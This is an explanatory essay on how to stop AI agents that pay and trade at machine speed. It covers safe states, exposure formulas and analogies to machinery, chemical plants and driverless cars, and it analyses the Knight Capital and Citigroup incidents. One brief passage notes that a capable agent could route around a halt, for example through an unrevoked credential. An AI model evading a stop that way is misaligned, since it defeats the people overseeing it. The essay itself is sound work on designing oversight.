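# Safe states and stop mechanisms for AI agents that pay and trade at machine speed

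## Why stopping an agent is not the same as making it safe

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions through tools, such as an interface for sending payments or placing trades. An agent with access to money can pay a company's invoices, buy goods for a customer or trade securities. It can do this at machine speed, meaning faster than a person can notice a problem and intervene. Stopping the agent prevents further actions, but it does not reverse payments that have already settled or close the agent's open market positions. Those positions keep gaining or losing value with nobody managing them.

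In engineering, a safe state is a condition, defined in advance, in which a system can remain after a stop without unacceptable risk. Software that pays and trades has no obvious safe state, yet the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to "come to a halt in a safe state". In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous systems, Perez (2026) lists the meaning of "safe state" among the hard questions that such provisions rarely answer.

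### One payment through the loop

Four parts of an agent matter when stopping it. The model produces text. The controlling program is ordinary software that repeatedly calls the model and acts on its output. The credentials are the keys or passwords that prove to a bank that this program may move money. The outside service is the bank, payment company or exchange that moves the money.

Suppose an agent that pays suppliers receives an invoice for €500. The controlling program sends the model the text of the invoice, some standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model returns a request to use the payment tool, specifying the amount, the account and a reference. So far nothing outside the company's own systems has changed. The controlling program checks the request against its developers' rules, such as a list of known suppliers or a maximum amount, then attaches the credentials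 and sends the instruction to the payment service. The service accepts it and returns a status such as "pending". The money reaches the supplier some time later, and at some point in this process the payment becomes final, meaning the payer can no longer revoke it. The controlling program passes the status back to the model and moves on to the next invoice.

Switching off an agent after it has sent a payment instruction does not by itself stop that payment. An opinion article in Gulf News considers this situation and concludes that the business would have to find out whether the payment was pending, completed or still possible to stop. Only the payment service can confirm this. Perez writes more generally that a stop in one place may leave the activity running elsewhere, because many actors share control of an agentic system. According to Gulf News, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre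 advised in August 2026 that ending an agent's own processes may not be enough, so emergency controls may have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the machines running their models.

### Who is watching, and how often

A person can approve each action, so the €500 payment waits until somebody clicks "yes". A person can instead supervise the agent, which pays on its own while the person watches and can step in. Or nobody follows the payments as they happen, and an accountant finds out about them the next morning.

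Having a person approve each action ("human in the loop") gives the most protection in theory, but it breaks down at high volume. If an agent issues 20 payments a second and each approval takes ten seconds, the company would need 200 people approving without a break, and many of them would probably have stopped reading the invoices by the afternoon. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, Breeden (2026) says of finance generally that having a person check everything agents do is "unlikely to be realistic". Several firms in the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. According to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查*, Hong Kong's securities regulator similarly wants controls in proportion to an agent's permissions and possible impact, and does not ask for human approval of every action.

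At the pace of household shopping, people can still feasibly approve an agent's payments. GoCardless' *Black Friday*, a press release from a UK payment company, reports a YouGov poll in which 37% of consumers would want to approve every transaction by an agent paying on their behalf. The company built a checkout for agents that keeps a human in the loop. GoCardless (2026) says it used that checkout in September 2026 to take the UK's first account-to-account payment through an agent, a recurring donation to a food-bank charity. Payments by agents are still new, and the adoption figures for finance need careful reading.

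The figure of 52% for the adoption of agents in finance comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which counted a firm as being in "active adoption" if it was at least piloting agentic AI. Of the respondents, 29% were piloting and 23% had reached the later stages of scaling and transforming. The university's announcement, Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), describes all 52% as "already experimenting", which understates how far the 23% had got. Saying that half of all firms use agents would overstate adoption. The sample was 352 financial firms, with a relatively high share of small ones, which volunteered to assess themselves between October 2025 and January 2026. Young technology firms reported more adoption (57%) than traditional institutions (45%).

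None of this is specific to agents that move money. Better evidence on those comes from a survey that the Bank of England ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator, and published in October 2026 as *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results for the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire. Four in five had deployed agents. Firms could report several kinds, and 80% had agents that support human decisions, 46% had agents that carry out actions within preset rules, 22% had agents that need approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting plans for the coming year. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the results describe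 the firms that took part, not the whole sector. They fit what is known of some large institutions, though. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times.

By contrast, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive. Most of the gap between 93% and 2% presumably comes from what each survey counted as autonomy. In any case, whether an agent is called autonomous is a poor guide to whether it needs a stop mechanism. An agent confined to preset rules, which would fall under the 46% in the UK survey, can still send many wrong payments if the rules permit them and nobody checks.

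### Four things that "stop" can mean

A stop is an intervention that ends or suspends an agent's ability to act. In the payment loop above, people who ask for a stop may want any of four results.

Operators may want to stop an agent from making new decisions, which they can do by cutting off the model. The controlling program may still hold a queue of payments that the model chose earlier, and it will send them unless somebody halts it too. If 300 payments of €500 are queued, €150,000 will go out after the model is cut off.

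A company that stops an agent may want to keep new instructions from reaching the payment service. Revoking the agent's credentials does this whatever the model produces, but only if the company revokes all of them. An agent with a bank key and a card number, for example, has two ways to pay. Perez adds that a sufficiently capable system can route around an attempt to halt it, so it could use a credential the company forgot to revoke. Revoking credentials also does not cancel a payment that the bank already holds for next Friday, because that payment needs no further instruction.

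Cancelling in-flight actions is a separate step. These are instructions already sent but not yet completed when the stop takes effect, and only the outside service can cancel them. If the company revokes the credentials first, it may lose its means of sending the cancellation requests.

Stopping an agent does not repair the effects of actions it has already completed. Someone has to get a refund from the supplier, make a trade in the opposite direction, or correct a record. This takes people and time, and often the goodwill of whoever received the money.

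Stopping an agent can also create a new risk. Suppose a trading agent buys €1 million of shares and is about to sell €1 million of index futures, contracts that would offset losses if the market fell. A stop between the two trades blocks all further instructions, as intended. The market then drops 2% and the firm loses €20,000, most of which the second trade would have offset. Similarly, stopping a payroll agent halfway through its payments leaves half the staff unpaid. A definition of a safe state for such agents would have to specify which positions and obligations may stay open, for how long, and who manages them in the meantime.

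Overriding an agent, unlike stopping it, means replacing or reversing a particular decision while the agent may keep running. Suppose a supervisor reverses a payment to the wrong supplier. If the agent misread one smudged invoice, that override is enough. If it has misread every invoice since that morning's software update, the override fixes one payment while the next twenty go out. Stopping the agent would prevent those twenty but would not reverse the wrong payment already made.

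### How much money leaves first

A simple formula gives the amount at risk between the moment when an agent goes wrong and the moment when the stop takes effect:

$$E = r \times a \times (t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{propagate}}) + F$$

Here $r$ is the number of transactions completed per second and $a$ is their average amount. The three times are how long it takes to notice the fault, how long it takes to decide to stop, and how long that decision takes to reach every part that has to act on it. The first is measured from when the first wrong transaction completes. $F$ is the value of the actions still in flight when the stop takes effect.

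In an invented example, an agent makes 20 payments of €500 each second, for a total of €10,000 a second. Noticing a fault takes 5 seconds, a person needs 30 seconds to decide what to do, and the stop takes 2 seconds to work.

| Arrangement | Delay | Payments completed | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides on the stop | 5 + 30 + 2 = 37 s | 740 | €370,000 |
| An automatic trigger stops the agent | 5 + 2 = 7 s | 140 | €70,000 |
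| No stop, but a spending cap of €50,000 | any | 100 | €50,000 |

The losses in the first two rows exclude in-flight payments. If each payment takes three seconds to complete, another 60, worth €30,000 in total, are in flight when the stop takes effect, and they will arrive unless the payment service cancels them. The calculations also treat every payment in the interval as wrong. If only one in ten is wrong, the loss falls to a tenth, but the fault is harder to spot, so detection probably takes longer.

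It is generous to assume that people will react within thirty seconds. Gulf News reports that OpenAI's rule for its most severe monitoring alerts is that staff should pause the activity concerned unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The default is sensible because nobody has to prove that something is wrong before the activity is paused. OpenAI did not write the rule for payments, but if the agent in the example kept running for those 30 minutes, it would send 36,000 payments worth €18 million. People may also fail to press a stop button at all. Perez recounts the case of a man who died ten days after an accident in February 2026 at a transit station near Boston, where he lay caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes while riders passed a marked stop button.

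An automatic trigger removes the decision time, but its false alarms delay legitimate payments. It does not shorten detection, which takes five of the remaining seven seconds.

The spending cap in the last row works differently because the payment service, or a gateway in front of it, keeps a running total and refuses any payment that would take it past €50,000. The agent in the example reaches that limit after five seconds and can then spend no more, however long the fault goes unnoticed. For this limit to hold, the total has to include payments in flight, or the €30,000 still on its way will be spent on top of the €50,000. One cap also has to cover all the agents and credentials that draw on the money, because ten agents with separate €50,000 caps can lose €500,000. A cap that resets every day limits only the daily loss, so a fault that runs for a week can cost seven times as much. In trading,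 a spending cap does not limit losses in the same way, because an agent that sells borrowed shares can end up owing far more than it received if the price climbs.

### Five questions for any stop mechanism

Stop mechanisms in factories, on exchanges and in payment systems look very unlike each other. Comparing them takes the same five questions each time:

- What is halted: the model, the controlling program, the credentials, or the service that executes the instructions?
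- Who or what triggers the halt, and on what evidence?
- How fast does it take effect, counting detection and decision as well as the mechanism itself?
- What state remains afterwards, in open positions, pending payments and unfinished work?
- Who may restart the system, and after which checks?

Perez draws a similar list from legal history, with four dimensions: what can technically be interrupted, who has the authority to interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts. A system that handles money also needs separate questions about speed and the state a stop leaves behind, as the formula and the half-finished trade show.

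Perez had two language models code some 1,400 incidents of harm from AI and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening. Where somebody could have stopped the system but did not, what was missing was mostly technical capacity for agentic systems, and mostly legal or institutional for informational and economic harms. Automated coding of incident reports is imprecise, so the proportions deserve some caution.

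Restarting a stopped agent can make it pay the same invoices twice. Suppose the stop interrupts the controlling program after it has sent a batch of payments but before it has recorded the bank's responses. When the program restarts, its records still list those invoices as unpaid, so it pays them again unless someone has first checked those records against the bank's.

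## Machinery and driverless cars: where a safe state is already defined

Under ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), an international standard better known as ISO 13850, releasing a factory machine's emergency stop button must not restart the machine. Releasing the button only allows somebody to restart the machine as a separate step, after inspecting it. For a payment agent, the equivalent would be to restore its credentials but hold its queued payments until somebody has compared the company's records with the bank's.

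The standard also requires that a single human action be enough to trigger the stop. The stop must work at all times, take priority over every other function and hold until a person deliberately releases it. It must end dangerous movement without creating new hazards or requiring further human action.

One ISO clause is much harder to apply to finance. It requires designers to build the stop so that the person deciding whether to press the button does not have to consider what will happen next. A lathe's designer has already worked that out, but anyone who stops a trading agent between a purchase and its hedge needs to know that the hedge is missing. To meet the requirement, the agent's developers would have to decide in advance what the button should do at every stage of a trade.

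An emergency stop also does not always switch everything off. An electromagnetic chuck, which grips a piece of metal while a machine cuts it, may have to stay on, because a spinning piece could fly off if the chuck lost power. A button normally covers the whole machine, but designers may divide a production line into sections with separate buttons if stopping all of it at once would add hazards, provided that it is clear which button stops what. A bank that runs one agent to buy shares and another to hedge them must likewise decide whether one button should stop both.

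ISO treats the emergency stop as an addition to guards and other safeguards, never as a replacement for them, and exempts machines on which it would not reduce the risk. An agent that makes one large, irrevocable transfer a month might well qualify for a similar exemption, because the money would be gone by the time anybody pressed the button. A limit on the transfer would have to reduce the risk instead.

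### Three ways to stop a machine

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defines three categories of stop in IEC 60204-1, its standard for the electrical equipment of machines. The middle column below follows *Stop Categories*, a summary by the robot manufacturer Universal Robots. The right-hand column is only an analogy, since the IEC wrote the categories with motors in mind.

| Stop category | What happens to the machine | Rough equivalent for an agent |
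|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off immediately | Revoke every credential at once |
| 1 | The machine makes a controlled stop, then power goes off | Complete or cancel half-finished transactions, then revoke the credentials |
| 2 | The machine makes a controlled stop and power stays on | Start nothing new, but keep the credentials so that somebody can manage what is open |

A category 0 stop gives up control of how the machine comes to rest, so it may not be the safest option. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that each joint in a robot arm brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may swing off its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path until it stands still. Machines can also coast after a stop command, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, part of the equipment maker's product documentation, warns people to keep out of the area until the movement has ended. Payments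 already in flight can also continue after a stop command, but people can't see them slowing down as they can with a machine.

Only categories 0 and 1 qualify as emergency stops, and the choice between them depends on a risk assessment of the machine, according to a manual from the motor manufacturer JVL that quotes the European edition of the standard. Category 2 leaves power on, so a faulty controller could start the machine moving again. Trading firms face a similar problem, because they need working credentials to reduce their exposure after a stop, but those credentials also make a faulty agent dangerous. The obvious solution is to remove all of the agent's access and give a person or a much simpler program enough access to reduce the exposure.

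### Why a chemical plant shuts down in order

Cutting the power to a chemical plant can cause the accident its operators were trying to prevent. Suppose a reactor contains a mixture that gives off heat as it reacts, and a pump circulates cooling water around the reactor. If the operators cut the power, the pump stops but the reaction continues. The mixture gets hotter, which makes it react faster and give off more heat, until the pressure forces open a relief valve or bursts the vessel. It would be safer to cut off the supply of fresh chemicals, keep cooling until the reaction has died down, release any remaining pressure gradually, and then stop the pump.

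Perez calls this a sequenced shutdown and shows that American law allows for it. Even when a federal court orders a dangerous workplace to shut down, the employer must be able to do so "in a safe and orderly manner". He also applies the idea to AI agents, where a clean stop has to close scheduled tasks and instructions already under way one after another.

If a plant's operators miss an alarm, an automatic system with its own sensors and valves can bring the plant to a defined safe state once a measurement crosses a threshold. If that fails, relief valves and physical containment provide further protection. Designers commonly set up the automatic system so that a loss of power or signal also moves the plant towards the safe state, although Perez notes that this is industry practice and not a requirement of the standard. An agent's credentials could similarly expire every few seconds unless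 a separate monitoring program renewed them. If the monitor crashed, the agent would lose its access, which suits an agent paying invoices better than one halfway through a hedge.

Such systems still depend on somebody reading the signals correctly. In November 2014, alarms at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, indicated high pressure in the equipment. Staff attributed it to a familiar problem with condensate, which they believed was mostly water. The cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. Attackers can also target the shutdown system itself. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware built to reprogram the safety controllers. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. For much the same reason, an agent's stop mechanism needs to be somewhere the agent cannot change it.

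The person who notices a danger may also have no authority to act on it. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of a unit order one. In a bank, that person might be an accounts clerk who sees the same invoice go out twice and has no access to the agent's controls.

A stopped system may then need something to hold it in place. On 5 July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. As Perez recounts, he set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to keep their pressure. The locomotive caught fire that night, and firefighters shut it down as the railway's instructions directed. The air slowly leaked out, the train rolled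 into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Switching off a burning locomotive was reasonable, but nobody there realised that the locomotive was also holding the train. An open trading position that a program has to keep adjusting is similar, because stopping the program also stops the adjustments.

### Where a driverless car can stop

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, defines a safe state as an operating mode, after a failure, "without an unreasonable level of risk". FAME's *Safe state* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, reproduces this definition. A car that can still drive slowly to the next exit may therefore be in a safe state while moving. Somebody has to judge what level of risk is unreasonable for each system before it goes on the road.

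The definition also helps only once the failure is detected. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary volume of the same standard, gives the example of a system that compares two temperature sensors and switches to its safe state if they differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors go wrong in the same way, their readings agree and the system doesn't switch. Using one copy of an AI model to check the payments of another carries the same risk, because both copies may misread an invoice in the same way.

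The computer scientist Hermann Kopetz argued that a safe state is a condition of the object under control, not of the computer controlling it (reported in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021). If a car's computer shuts down at 100 km/h, the car is not in a safe state. By the same reasoning, switching off an agent's model does not by itself create a safe state, because the bank account or portfolio is what has to be safe.

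For some vehicles, the safe state is easy to find. *Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles* (2017) describes an unmanned vehicle that protects work on the hard shoulder of a motorway. Its developers could choose standstill as the safe state, which made the project feasible. They acknowledged that a vehicle built to do more would be harder to design because it would need a safe state for each situation it might meet.

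For driverless cars, the engineering body SAE International defines a "minimal risk condition" in its standard J3016 as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a car cannot or should not continue its trip. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) equates this with ISO 26262's safe state and concludes that most parts of the automated system need costly backups, so that no single fault can prevent the car from reaching that condition.

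Other engineers distinguish a minimal risk condition from a safe state. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) follows Stolte and colleagues in holding that a car's minimal risk condition may still be riskier than people are prepared to accept. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, describe it as the least risky state available in the circumstances. The distinction seems right. A car that has stopped in the middle lane of a motorway tunnel because its steering failed may have reached the least risky state available, but nobody would call it safe. Similarly, an agent that has stopped in the least bad way available may still not be in a safe state.

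Under the UN's Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways, a system that can no longer cope signals the driver to take over and meanwhile keeps driving. If the driver does not respond, the car brings itself to a halt with a "minimum risk manoeuvre". The manoeuvre begins no earlier than ten seconds after the signal started, though after a severe fault it may begin at once. In ten seconds, a car at 130 km/h covers about 360 metres, and the payment agent in the earlier example, making 20 payments of €500 each second, would send 200 payments worth €100,000 in total. The delay makes sense for a car that can still steer while the driver looks up from a phone, but much less for an agent that somebody wants to stop because its decisions are wrong.

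It also matters which part of the car carries out the stop. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* finds that the literature differs on this. In a technical report from ISO, the automated driving system itself carries out the stop, whereas one research design uses a separate system. A separate system looks better for a payment agent, at least where the agent's own controlling program may have failed.

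Restarting after a stop has received less attention. Under EU rules, a fully automated car may leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause is gone. Kröger and Brettin collected nearly 30 possible causes, including flash ice, hardware faults and passengers who interfere with the car, and found almost no guidance in the rules on what to do if the cause persists. The car then has to move somewhere else or wait for someone to collect it. The decision may fall to a remote operator who has had little to do for hours and may be responsible for several cars. The operator suddenly has to understand one car's situation from incomplete data, and Kröger and Brettin consider mistakes rather likely then.

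### Two kinds of bad stop in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but struck her, ran over her and stopped. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise's lawyers hired to reconstruct the collision, found that the car's software had detected an impact but wrongly classified it as a collision with the side of the car. The software was programmed to respond to a side collision by pulling over out of traffic, so the taxi drove on with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour (12 km/h) before it stopped again.

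Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump, since a car blocking a lane may cause another crash. It was the wrong response here because the software had lost track of the pedestrian. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating. California suspended Cruise's driverless taxi permits, Perez notes, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded to such collisions.

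Waymo, a rival operator owned by Alphabet, had nearly the opposite problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Many of its taxis stopped at junctions and held up the traffic behind them. Waymo says its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day. But in some cases the car first sends a request to remote staff to confirm what to do. The power cut produced so many requests at once that staff could not keep up, and the cars waited.

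This can happen quickly. In an invented example, each request takes 20 seconds and 30 people are answering, so they can handle 90 requests a minute. If 150 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute, and after ten minutes 600 cars are waiting. The last car will wait at a junction for nearly seven minutes. A bank whose agents refer all unusual payments to a person would have the same problem on a day when most payments looked unusual, when customers would probably also need their money urgently.

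No simple rule would have worked in both cases. If every driverless car stayed where it was after any doubt, the Cruise taxi would not have dragged the pedestrian, but more cars would have blocked San Francisco's junctions during the power cut. A rule to clear the road first would have kept the junctions freer, but the taxi would still have dragged the pedestrian. Whether a stationary car was safe depended on whether someone was under it in the first case and on the surrounding traffic in the second. A safe state therefore requires a correct reading of the situation as well as working brakes. It must also remain acceptable when hundreds of machines enter it together, which is easy to miss when testing one car at a time.

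### What a portfolio lacks

A car with its brakes on has a physical rest state. Friction has used up its energy of motion, and it will be in the same place an hour later unless something hits it. A portfolio has no such state, since prices go on moving after the agent stops. If a position is worth $V$ and its price typically moves by a fraction $\sigma$ in a day, independently of the day before, the typical gain or loss after $T$ days is about

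$$V \times \sigma \times \sqrt{T}$$

A stopped car that is off the road can be left there with little harm while engineers work out what went wrong, but a portfolio's possible loss grows during the investigation. If daily price moves are independent, €1 million of shares that typically move 1% a day will typically gain or lose about €10,000 over one day and €20,000 over four.

The readings differ too. A pressure gauge may be faulty, but it measures what the operators need to know, whereas no instrument measures whether a payment is the one the customer wanted. A transfer to the wrong supplier looks just like a transfer to the right one until somebody compares it with an invoice or a contract, so a threshold on the amount or number of payments will catch only some faults.

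A stopped payment agent is more like a parked car than a stopped trading agent is. A payment agent with no instructions in progress, no payments scheduled at the bank and no bills falling due could stay off for a while without harming anybody. But if the company pays its staff at noon on Friday, stopping the agent on Wednesday is safe only until somebody has to run the payroll by hand.

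## Knight Capital, 2012: forty-five minutes without a working stop

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its software sent millions of unwanted orders to the market over about 45 minutes. The orders left Knight with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them later. Knight lost more than $460 million on these positions.

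The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an administrative order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. Many early reports give a loss of $440 million, Knight's first estimate. Knight later reported $461.1 million, including related costs.

### A reused flag and a missed server

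The fault was in Knight's order router, a program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. If a customer wants to buy 1,000 shares, the router might send orders for 100 at a time until it has bought all 1,000.

Knight's router had an old function called Power Peg, which used a counter to stop sending orders once it had bought enough shares. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its developers moved the counter to another part of the program, which broke Power Peg, but nobody tested it afterwards. If anything switched Power Peg on again, it would keep sending orders no matter how many shares it had already bought.

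In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to start a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight's developers wrote new router code for it. They meant it to replace Power Peg, and they reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to an order. A "yes" meant that the order belonged to the new programme if the server had the new code, but it still meant "run Power Peg" on a server with the old code.

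Staff installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

At about 8:01 on 1 August, one of Knight's systems began e-mailing staff about a "Power Peg disabled" error. It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Reading them could have given staff nearly an hour and a half to look for the fault before it cost Knight any money.

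When the market opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. Over the next 45 minutes, Power Peg turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to the router.

### Trying to repair the router while it traded

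Senior staff saw large positions building up at the open. The Irish Times' *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* reports, citing unnamed sources, that exchange officials and Knight employees sent alarmed messages to Knight's managers within minutes. Yet nobody stopped the program for more than half an hour. Market insiders told the newspaper they were bewildered, because trading firms typically have a simple command that halts trading at once. In the exposure formula, detection time was short and decision time made up most of the 45 minutes.

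Knight had no procedure for a serious incident. It relied mainly on its technology team, which tried to find the cause while the router kept trading. According to Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012), Knight had disabled the faulty program by 10:15.

One attempted repair made things worse. The team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, a natural thing to try when a system fails on the first day of new software. But incoming orders still carried the flag set to "yes", and without the new code those seven servers also treated it as an instruction to run Power Peg, so Knight now had eight faulty servers instead of one. The SEC did not say when this happened or how much of the loss it caused.

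To roll back safely, the team would also have had to clear the flag on incoming orders or keep those orders away from the router. Disconnecting the router from the market would have been simpler because it didn't require understanding the fault first. The SEC faulted Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Staff may have hesitated because the router handled at least 1% of trading in US-listed shares, and disconnecting it would have left many customers without service. Customers lost that service anyway, and City AM's *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades* reports that Knight had to send clients to rival firms to complete their orders.

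### Why no limit held the orders back

Knight checked customers' orders before they reached the router, and there was nothing wrong with the 212 orders. The error arose in the router itself, the last program before the exchange, where Knight did not compare outgoing orders with incoming ones. The router's price limit did not cover these orders because they had arrived before the market opened, for the opening auction.

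The unwanted shares piled up in an internal account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled customer order. Knight had set a limit of $2 million on this account, but no automatic control enforced it. Staff monitored positions on a screen that showed trades only after they had happened. The screen gave no alerts, did not display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the new ones were coming from.

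Knight also had no firm-wide exposure limit that would automatically block further orders. Some trading groups had limits, but these did not count outstanding orders. One group had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded set limits on profit and loss, but nobody had applied the idea to the router. When Knight's compliance department reviewed the firm's controls in 2011, it mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

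Knight had also missed an earlier warning. In October 2011, one of its desks left test data in a live system after a weekend exercise, quoted prices from it on Monday morning and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) found that Knight had broken the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of the orders they send. The $12 million penalty, announced in October 2013, was the first under the rule.

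### Getting rid of the positions

Stopping the router did not reverse the trades Knight had already made. EU rules now require trading firms to have "kill functionality" that cancels all their unexecuted orders at once, but this would also have left the resulting positions in place.

Because Knight had bought and sold similar amounts, a fall in the whole market would have cost it relatively little. If every share had dropped 1%, Knight would have lost $35 million on the shares it held and gained $31.5 million on those it had sold short. The danger was in individual stocks, because Knight's own orders had distorted their prices. In 37 of them, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%. City AM reports that shares in Wizzard Software, a tiny company, rose to $14.76 after closing at $3.50 the day before. A firm that buys a thinly traded share heavily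 pays more and more for it, then pushes the price back down when it sells.

Knight could not wait for better prices because the positions left it with serious problems meeting capital requirements for brokers. Many of its short sales were also of shares it had not borrowed or arranged to borrow but would have to deliver to the buyers. It therefore had to flatten its positions, meaning trade out of them until no market exposure remained. INSEAD Knowledge's *Knight Capital Group* describes the result as a fire sale, in which Knight's rush to reduce its risk forced it to sell some holdings cheaply. A Bloomberg report reposted in MasterFeeds' *(BN) #Knight Survives Another Day With Short-Term Financing* (2012), citing one unnamed person, says Knight turned to Goldman Sachs on the day of the incident to buy the positions.

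By the following day, Knight had exited its entire erroneous position, according to a company statement in The Global Treasurer's *Knight Capital Suffers US$440m Trading Loss from Software Glitch* (2012). The final loss was about 7% of the value of the positions. On 6 August, Knight raised $400 million from investors to stay in business.

Cancelling the trades would have spared Knight much of its loss, but only the exchange could do that. The New York Stock Exchange identified irregular trading in 140 stocks and cancelled trades in six of them, City AM reports. According to *SEC* (2012), a news item from the law firm CMS, SEC chair Mary Schapiro defended the outcome, saying that clear rules on which trades exchanges could cancel had given the market certainty. Without such rules, the people who had traded with Knight would not have known whether they still owned what they had bought.

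Goldman Sachs fared better after a similar error in options, contracts that give the right to buy or sell a share at a set price. The SEC found that a configuration error had turned the bank's conditional orders into live ones priced at $1 each, and about 1.5 million contracts traded within minutes of the open. Exchanges later cancelled or repriced many of those trades under their rules on clear errors. A firm's losses from a runaway program therefore depend partly on whether the exchange will undo the trades, which a faster stop does not change.

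### What an earlier stop would have left

The exposure formula roughly estimates what Knight would have held if somebody had stopped the router sooner. Knight made four million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,480 a second. Its final positions, long and short combined, were $6.65 billion, or about $1,660 per trade. Multiplying the two gives about $2.5 million in positions added each second. The table assumes that trades, positions and losses all grew at a constant rate, and it leaves out orders in flight.

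| Time until the stop takes effect | Trades | Positions left | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 89,000 | $148 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | 444,000 | $739 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | 4 million | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

Popper (2012), in the *New York Times*, also put the loss at about $10 million a minute. The rate almost certainly varied, because the rollback added seven faulty servers partway through. Small positions are easier to sell without moving the price, so an early stop would probably have cost less than shown in the table. But even after one minute, Knight would have had $148 million of unwanted positions to dispose of.

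At the same constant rate, the account with the $2 million limit would have reached it in less than a second. If the router had stopped sending orders at that point, the incident would have ended before anyone at Knight knew about it.

### Citigroup, 2022: 711 warnings and one click

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade. The order screen had separate fields for the dollar value and the number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. At about $7,700 a unit, this created a $444 billion basket of orders in 349 stocks. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, later fined the firm and each published its findings in a *Final Notice* (2024).

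The trader checked the total, but the field showing it relied on a price feed that was down. The software used −1 as the price instead, so the field showed −58,000,000, and the trader was expecting 58 million.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The other 646 were soft blocks, and the trader dismissed all of them with one click. One soft block, at the bottom of the list, should have shown the total value of the basket but showed only that market data was missing. A second pop-up showed that orders worth $196 billion were still going ahead, and the trader clicked "OK".

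| What happened | Amount stopped | Amount remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered the basket | none | $444 billion |
| The trader dismissed 646 soft blocks | none | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled 58 orders | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| The trading system rejected seven orders | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended 242 orders during trading | $163 billion | $26 billion |
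| The trader cancelled the rest at 09:10:30 | $24.6 billion | $1.4 billion, already sold |

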